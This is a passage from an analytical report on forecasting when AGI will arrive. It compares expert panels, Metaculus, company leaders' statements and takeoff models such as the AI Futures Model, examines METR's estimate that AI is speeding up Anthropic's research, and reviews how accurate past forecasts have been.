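The panel counts a system as AGI only if it beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, is on sale, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An AGI that a company kept in its laboratory would not count. The panelists were also forecasting when more than half of them would *agree* that such a system exists. The panel's dates should therefore be later than its members' dates for when AGI will first exist, by an amount that nobody has measured.

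Questions about what panelists would say are easy to misread. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute itself first reported answers to such questions as plain probabilities, and corrected the text after readers objected.

The same experts gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. So they expect about twenty years between that point and general agreement that AGI exists. Anyone who extends METR's trend straight to AGI assumes the gap will be much shorter, but the trend contains no evidence about its length.

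Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, has to settle each question publicly, so it writes criteria that an outsider can check. On 26 July 2026, its AGI forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The criteria can make these dates too early or too late as estimates of when AGI will arrive. A system might pass every listed test and still be poor at most office jobs, but some of the criteria include robotics, which AGI as defined here does not need. The forecasts have also moved a great deal, with the average expected wait on Metaculus falling from about 50 years to about five within a five-year window, according to Forethought.

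### What company leaders say

Company leaders give the earliest dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that the vast majority of panel forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Leaders of AI companies see models before anyone outside the company does, and they know how much they plan to spend on the next one. They also benefit if people believe their forecasts, because an early date helps them attract investors, staff and the attention of officials. This doesn't show that the dates are wrong, but planners should want support for them beyond the speaker's position. Few of these forecasts come with probabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest in February 2025, when he called AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost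 certain by 2030.

An expert's forecast can change within a few months. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. He defined it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as the physical intelligence of athletes. In May, after Google's developer conference, he told Axios he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. About ten days after the conference, at Stanford, he said 2030, give or take a year.

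Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, presents Hassabis's January and May timelines as contradictory and sides with the January one. The two ranges overlap only at 2031, and their midpoints are about three and a half years apart. A listener can't tell whether Hassabis changed his mind after four months of progress, had a looser definition of AGI in mind in May (the quoted remarks don't include one), or spoke more boldly after a product launch. In the January interview, he had objected to people turning AGI into a marketing term.

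News outlets also sometimes report old forecasts as new. NDTV's article presented a 2024 remark by Elon Musk as his current prediction. In that remark, he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years", which meant 2025 or 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he had also named the end of 2025. Anyone collecting such forecasts should record the date of each statement and count from there.

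### The current dates together

Another survey shows how much earlier forecast dates can be when the definition is loose. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but a larger one would also produce such answers, because today's models arguably meet the definition.

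| Who | When asked | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April to May 2026 | most panelists agree that AI on sale beats top-tenth professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | median 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
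| Superforecasters (same panel) | April to May 2026 | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI", by set criteria | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system", by set criteria | October 2032 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | a wide range of intellectual tasks at a well-trained person's level | 47% say now or within two years |
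| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | "superintelligence" | as early as 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | all human cognitive abilities, plus physical intelligence | 2031 to 2036 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | AGI, with no definition in the quoted remarks | 2029 to 2031 |

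Nobody should average the last column. It mixes medians, ranges and shares of respondents, and the rows describe at least six different events.

### From a conditional to an unconditional date

To remove the condition from the panel's 2050, multiply by the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. If *G(t)* is the chance of arrival by year *t* given arrival before 2100, the plain chance is

$$F(t) = 0.8 \times G(t)$$

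Besides the 40% by 2050 worked out earlier, this gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the year in which *F* reaches 50%, so *G* must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% points, so linear interpolation puts the median at about 2057. The correct summary of the experts' view is therefore "an even chance by the late 2050s", about seven years later than the figure people quote.

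The same step gives a date for the planner in the first section, for whom a year's delay cost nine times as much as a year of early readiness. That planner needs the 10% date, where *G* is 12.5%. The institute's summary has no figure that early. If the chance rises evenly from 2026 to 2039, the date is about 2033. If the chance starts low and builds up, the date is somewhat later. This planner would therefore need to be ready in the 2030s, even though the panel's median is in the late 2050s.

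All this is approximate, because 80% and 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. In an invented panel of three, one member gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 50% and 50%, and the third gives 100% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 24%, 25% and 60%, with a median of 25%. An analyst with the individual answers would multiply each person's two probabilities before combining the results.

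### A procedure for combining forecasts

The first step is to choose one milestone and keep only the forecasts that come close to it. For AGI as defined here, the forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil are close enough. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The panel's milestone is stricter but similar. HLMI also covers physical tasks, so its date is probably too late for AGI. The Cybernews definition is much too loose.

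The next step is to check which stage each forecast refers to. Kokotajlo forecasts when a system will exist, whereas the panel forecasts when there will also be a product and agreement about it. If nobody has measured the delay between two stages, it is better to state the direction of the error than to invent a correction.

Planners also need to check which experts rely on the same evidence. In November 2026 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, voiced alarm about the near term. Mother Jones describes METR's report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind such warnings, and notes that the circle is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. The AI Futures Project's original model, which its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises towards slightly earlier dates, also relied on METR's time horizons, so combining it with a METR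 projection partly counts the same measurements twice.

A standard formula shows how little such extra voices add. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8 (an assumption), three people count as 1.15. Language models are an extreme case. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a survey question on extinction or permanent disempowerment to 241 models. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, while those of human researchers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published polls. At the same assumed correlation, all 241 count as 1.25 forecasters. A planner who asks several chatbots for an AGI date and finds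 that they agree has learned very little.

Finally, average whole distributions instead of medians. For each date, take every forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived, multiply it by that forecaster's weight, and add up the results:

$$F(t) = w_1F_1(t) + w_2F_2(t) + \dots, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots = 1$$

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord suggests that a mixture of the experts' probability distributions is a reasonable choice. It keeps both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and a list of medians leaves out each expert's own uncertainty.

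Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 is useful to compare with the panel's because the two differ widely. Ord reads Kokotajlo as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term and 13% during the one after. The table fits both forecasts to the four scenarios, assuming equal weights, straight lines between the published points, and a 12% chance for Kokotajlo's very late scenario, which he has said only is above 10%.

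| Scenario | Kokotajlo | Expert panel | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (by end of 2028) | 28% | 4% | 16% |
| Middle (2029 to 2035) | 45% | 11% | 28% |
| Late (2036 to 2050) | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Very late (after 2050 or never) | 12% | 60% | 36% |

The mixture is probably biased towards later dates. The panel was forecasting a later stage, and Kokotajlo said in November that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027 after all, so his current distribution is presumably earlier than the one used here.

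Equal weights are hard to defend, and many planners would trust a panel over one person. But the choice of weights affects the early dates less than one might think. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, which means he sees a 50% chance of arrival by then. Even if his forecast gets only a fifth of the weight and the panel sees no chance at all by 2030, the combined forecast still reaches 10% that year. A planner who needs the 10% date can therefore justify a later deadline only if Kokotajlo's forecast deserves less than a fifth of the weight.

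## Modelling how automated AI research changes the date

A trend line projects the pace at which people have been improving AI into the future. Once AI does much of that work, the pace will depend on how capable AI already is, and a date based on the past trend could be years too late. A forecast that assumes automation will speed up progress could instead be too early, because if each improvement takes more research than the one before, AI's help may only keep progress from slowing down.

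Forecasters model this by treating AI capability as both an input to AI research and a product of it. The best-known model comes from the AI Futures Project. In April 2026, its forecasters' median dates for the automated coder were mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). By November, they thought AI would probably be able to do all of AI research sometime in 2027. Many kinds of evidence changed their forecasts, but METR's report on one company, Anthropic, influenced them most.

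### From brain comparisons to feedback

The oldest approach does not model AI speeding up its own development. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, and predicted that AI would reach human level when computers matched that speed, which he expected supercomputers to do in 2010. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to *train* something like a human brain. She also forecast improvements in algorithms and converted them into the extra computing power that would have had the same effect. Forecasters call the combined quantity "effective compute". Her median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

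Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) set the requirement for AGI in the same way and added a feedback loop, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains in its review of earlier work. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. The amount of research done depends partly on the share of tasks automated. A formula from growth economics, in which new ideas become steadily harder to find, converts that research into better software. Better software raises effective compute, which allows AI to automate more tasks.

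With Davidson's own settings, the model's date for AGI was 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, uses METR's time horizons instead of the comparison with the brain to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need.

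The calculation starts with a forecast of the computing power and staff that the leading AI company will have. The forecasters allow for slower growth in both, since chip production, investment, energy and recruitment could all run into limits.

The next step is to decide what time horizon an automated coder requires. Kokotajlo's median in December was three years at an 80% success rate. The model also lets each doubling of the horizon come more easily than the last. The argument is that AI will eventually beat people at software tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. With constant doublings, it never would. Kokotajlo's date depends heavily on this choice. When he switched to constant doublings and kept his other settings, the automated coder arrived five years later than before, in 2034. With constant doublings every four months, it arrived in 2030.

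METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely. METR's alternative has 8 parameters rather than 33, which makes it easier to check, but it treats programming and research judgement as one skill, so it can't be used to forecast the takeoff that follows.

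The AI Futures Model separates coding from research taste because they speed up research in different ways. Automated coding lets a company set up its experiments faster, but the experiments still have to wait for computing power. Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps even when a company can't run more of them. To estimate how fast AI's taste will improve, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had progressed from the level of weak human performers to that of strong ones on other measures.

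The model has three milestones after the automated coder. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human AI researchers unnecessary. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this milestone is reached when a system could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. TED-AI is close to AGI as defined here. Superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

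The forecasters describe their translation from AI research ability to general ability as very rough, so defence planners should trust the model's AGI dates less than its dates for the automated coder.

Finally, a computer runs the calculation many times, drawing a new value for each uncertain parameter on each run. The share of runs in which a milestone has arrived by a given year is the estimated probability that it will arrive by then. Only some of the parameter ranges come from data. The rest are intuitive guesses, so the spread of dates partly reflects how unsure the forecasters feel.

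The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December, Lifland's model runs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found and for possible shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder's arrival and 60% within three years.

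### What moved the medians in April and August

By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute this to METR's improved data, results from new models and two changed estimates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that both men's dates for TED-AI were now about a year and a half earlier.

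The shorter doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. Going from three years to one saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The best 80% horizon in early 2026 was about nine doublings short of a work-year, and saving a month and a half on each comes to more than a year. (In the full model the doublings speed up, so both effects are smaller.)

In August, the project partly answered METR's criticism by adding a method that relies much less on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives most weight to coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and *d* the doubling time of *U* − 1, then

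$$\text{time to automated coder} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time, counting from August 2026.

| Setting | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
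| *U* − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | spring 2030 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift matters most, but it is hard to measure. The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a company survey, and staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

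A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection: no speedup of human programmers, however large, shows that AI can work without them. If AI does 19 of every 20 hours of work instantly and people do the last one, coding is twenty times faster, but it would still stop without the people. The full model is meant to address this by tracking how many kinds of coding task AI can do, but it still relies on a guess about how hard the last few will be.

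The third method extrapolates revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and the AI Futures Project had to guess what revenue would correspond to an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they concede they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift numbers.

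Overall, the August medians were only slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his runs were overconfident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The team also modelled a somewhat slower takeoff, because a company that discovers a better algorithm still has to train a new model to benefit from it.

For planners, the most important change in August was the project's clarification that it now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. All its dates are therefore conditional on that pace.

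### When feedback makes progress speed up

A short formula shows what these models disagree about. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Growth economists often assume that

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where *k* is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of *A*. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

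Suppose that AI does the research, so that *R* rises in step with *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

and each doubling of *A* multiplies it by 2 to the power *λ* − *β*. Growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Take *λ* = 0.6 as an example. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.07, and progress keeps accelerating. If *β* is 0.75, each doubling multiplies it by about 0.90, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

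The time each doubling takes changes by the inverse of that factor. Small differences add up over ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Where the ratio comes from | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | the takeoff model behind *AI 2027* | 1.6 years |
| 0.93 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | 3.7 years |
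| 1.00 | *λ* = *β* | 5 years |
| 1.11 | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.75 | 8.3 years |
| 1.20 | median settings of the AI Futures Model | 13 years |

The two ratios from the AI Futures Project measure the time for AI's speed-up of research to double, which is a slightly different quantity. The 1.20 figure assumes that only research taste improves, with no extra computing power or better coding. The full model includes both, so its takeoff is faster than that row suggests. The forecasters are very unsure of this ratio, which was below 1 in 38% of their simulations and at or below the *AI 2027* value in 17%.

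Progress can accelerate slowly at first even when the ratio is below 1. At 0.93, the second doubling is only about two weeks shorter than the first, and an outside observer could easily miss the change.

### Scarce computing power for experiments

The formula above treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments need chips. Assume, for illustration, that effort depends equally on labour *L* and on computing power for experiments *C*:

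$$R = \sqrt{L\,C}$$

If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay fixed, *R* grows only with the square root of *A*, and growth speeds up only if *λ*/2 is greater than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, that condition fails, so the same AI no longer accelerates growth. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 0.87, compared with 1.07 before.

Companies keep buying chips, so the shortage is never quite this strict. Lifland also expects a company with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Better research taste gets more out of the same chips, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks taste would drive any very fast takeoff. But a blockade or embargo that stopped chip deliveries would weaken the feedback as well as slow the training of new models.

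The square-root formula also shows why a large gain in individual productivity can produce a modest gain in overall progress. With *λ* = 0.6, multiplying labour by ten without adding chips roughly triples research effort but only doubles the rate of progress.

### Mistakes in the AI 2027 model

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* left out much of this. With median settings, it gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The new model, from December 2025, gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to errors in the old model.

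The most serious error was that the old model in effect set *β* to zero, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, however hard new ideas became to find. The forecasters admit they hadn't noticed this assumption. They also found a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone. Correcting these errors and related estimates accounted for about two of the five years. Three other changes added about a year each: including the computing power needed for experiments, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and revising estimates, mostly of time horizons.

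At the time, Lifland had suspected something was wrong. His own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, while a second version of the model gave December 2028. His rule of adding time for unknown mistakes worked better than the model, at least as judged in December 2025. But it can't have been very reliable either, because a year later he was moving his dates sharply earlier.

Takeoff models increasingly shape expectations and investment, so Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test them as thoroughly as climate and economic models. So far, most of the detailed corrections to this model have come from the people who built it. METR's note is an exception. Its criticism of the time-horizon parameter led to the use of uplift, which is easier to interpret, and anyone can now compare the two methods.

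### How much research AI was doing in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. Having Claude lead more of the work doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster. If the remaining 74% sets the pace, or if every project is waiting for chips, progress will hardly change. At that point Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling of its pace.

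OpenAI claimed the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. More than half the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In a paper that the Brazilian magazine Exame covered in September, more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

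None of this measured how much faster AI itself was improving. METR tried to measure that in its November report on Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

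Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. With the lower figure of 1.4, AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

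The economists Ramez Naam cites attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but higher spending could still have contributed by paying for more staff, more experiments or better training data. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents are becoming dependable only slowly on real tasks is harder to reconcile with a doubling of pace. One possible explanation is that METR's figure applies only to well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautions that the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate real improvement. METR also cautions that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. AI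 can also assist researchers effectively long before it is reliable alone, and METR found that most of Anthropic's gains still came from assistance.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even so, the reported gain is consistent with overall progress becoming only twice as fast. In the square-root example, 12 times the labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast. The exponents in that example were invented, so the close match is a coincidence, but scarce chips could produce a gap of roughly this size between productivity and overall progress.

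The evidence is somewhat stronger because METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The speed-up is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a ministry that tracks only public models may be slow to notice it.

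But outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his, and that METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

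Even a confirmed doubling would not show that *λ* is greater than *β*. When AI first adds a large amount of research labour, progress speeds up whichever exponent is larger. Which one is larger becomes clear only later, as the gain grows or fades. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

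### What a faster pace does to the date

The date depends more on whether the speed-up keeps growing than on how large it is now. The table compares a speed-up that stays constant with one that doubles every year. Both cases use the illustrative assumption that in November 2026 AGI was still ten years away at the pace of progress before October 2025.

| Speed-up in November 2026 | If it stays constant | If it doubles every year |
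|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | late 2033 | mid-2029 |
| 2 times | late 2031 | early 2029 |

Raising the speed-up from 1.4 to 2 brings the date forward by about two years if the speed-up is constant, but by only about five months if it grows. Changing from a constant speed-up to a growing one brings the date forward by three to four and a half years.

Most forecasters who read METR's report took it as a sign that the speed-up will grow. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. The gains may come more slowly than this comparison suggests, because research directions are much harder to check than proofs.

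The AI Futures Project changed its forecast more sharply. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that all of the project's forecasters now thought this milestone was likely to arrive during 2027, and that they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR found. thezvi himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to one report.

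These forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. As of late 2026, that assumption could fail. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have opposed it. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 without a slowdown is 50%, the middle of the group's range, and there is a 30% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to push AGI past 2028, then the unconditional chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 35%. The chance for the whole early scenario is at least that, because it runs a year longer.

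The previous section's equal mixture of Kokotajlo's older forecast and the expert panel's gave the early scenario a 16% probability. Replacing his older forecast with this 35% raises the mixture to at least 20%. The increase is small because the panel gives the early scenario only 4%. The panel's members had not seen METR's report, so a planner who uses the mixture now is combining a forecast that reflects the November evidence with one that doesn't.

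## Checking forecasts against what has happened

Until AGI exists, we can only check forecasts of its arrival whose dates have passed. All of these have been wrong, including Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010. These failures don't show that forecasters tend to expect AGI too soon, because a forecast that is too late can't be shown to be wrong until AGI arrives.

Many forecasters have also predicted things that anyone can check within a few years, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues. Since 2022, most of them have underestimated how fast AI would improve. But company leaders have tended to predict developments too early, as have people who expected jobs to change quickly or the public and governments to react quickly.

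Judging a forecaster takes many predictions, because even someone who is rightly 80% sure will be wrong one time in five. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted with 80% confidence that no general-purpose model would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old that year, and its author conceded in August that the prediction had probably already failed. We can learn almost nothing about the author's skill from this one forecast.

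### The older predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. About a third placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. (A popular theory that people predict AI just in time to save their own lives did badly: only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

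The paper's best-known claim, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether the person was an expert, so Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. These groups seem to differ, but Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and they do not show which group is more accurate.

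Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why such predictions might be poor. Experts do best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead never does. That still applies to AGI dates, but much less to a forecast that a named benchmark will reach a stated score by December. Many of the old predictions were also so vague that Armstrong had to decide for himself which date the author meant.

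Forecasters may still prefer dates about twenty years away. When each forecast was made, the conditional medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were 21 years away for superforecasters and 24 for experts, and AI researchers' date for HLMI was about 18 years away. This could easily be coincidence, but it is a reason to ask what evidence supports these dates.

### Most capability forecasts were too slow

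The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions. So far 38 have known answers, and four of those were about AI. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth concerned when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the experts had given these four results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

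These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 were 0.60 million tonnes among experts and 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the present trend would continue. Taking the group's median improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a planner can reasonably ask anyone whose forecast departs from a trend to explain why.

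The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same kind of error. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so two or three problems account for much of the surprise.

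Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, found similar misses on other measures. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI passed that score a year early.

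Todd attributes his slow forecasts partly to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace that had begun in 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He may have overcorrected on revenue, where he expected $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

A group of 421 volunteers forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores their answers to a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, advertised on social media and in its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

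| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
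| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the revenue error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even with the right figure, the faster growth rates respondents had in mind would have produced only about $19 billion.

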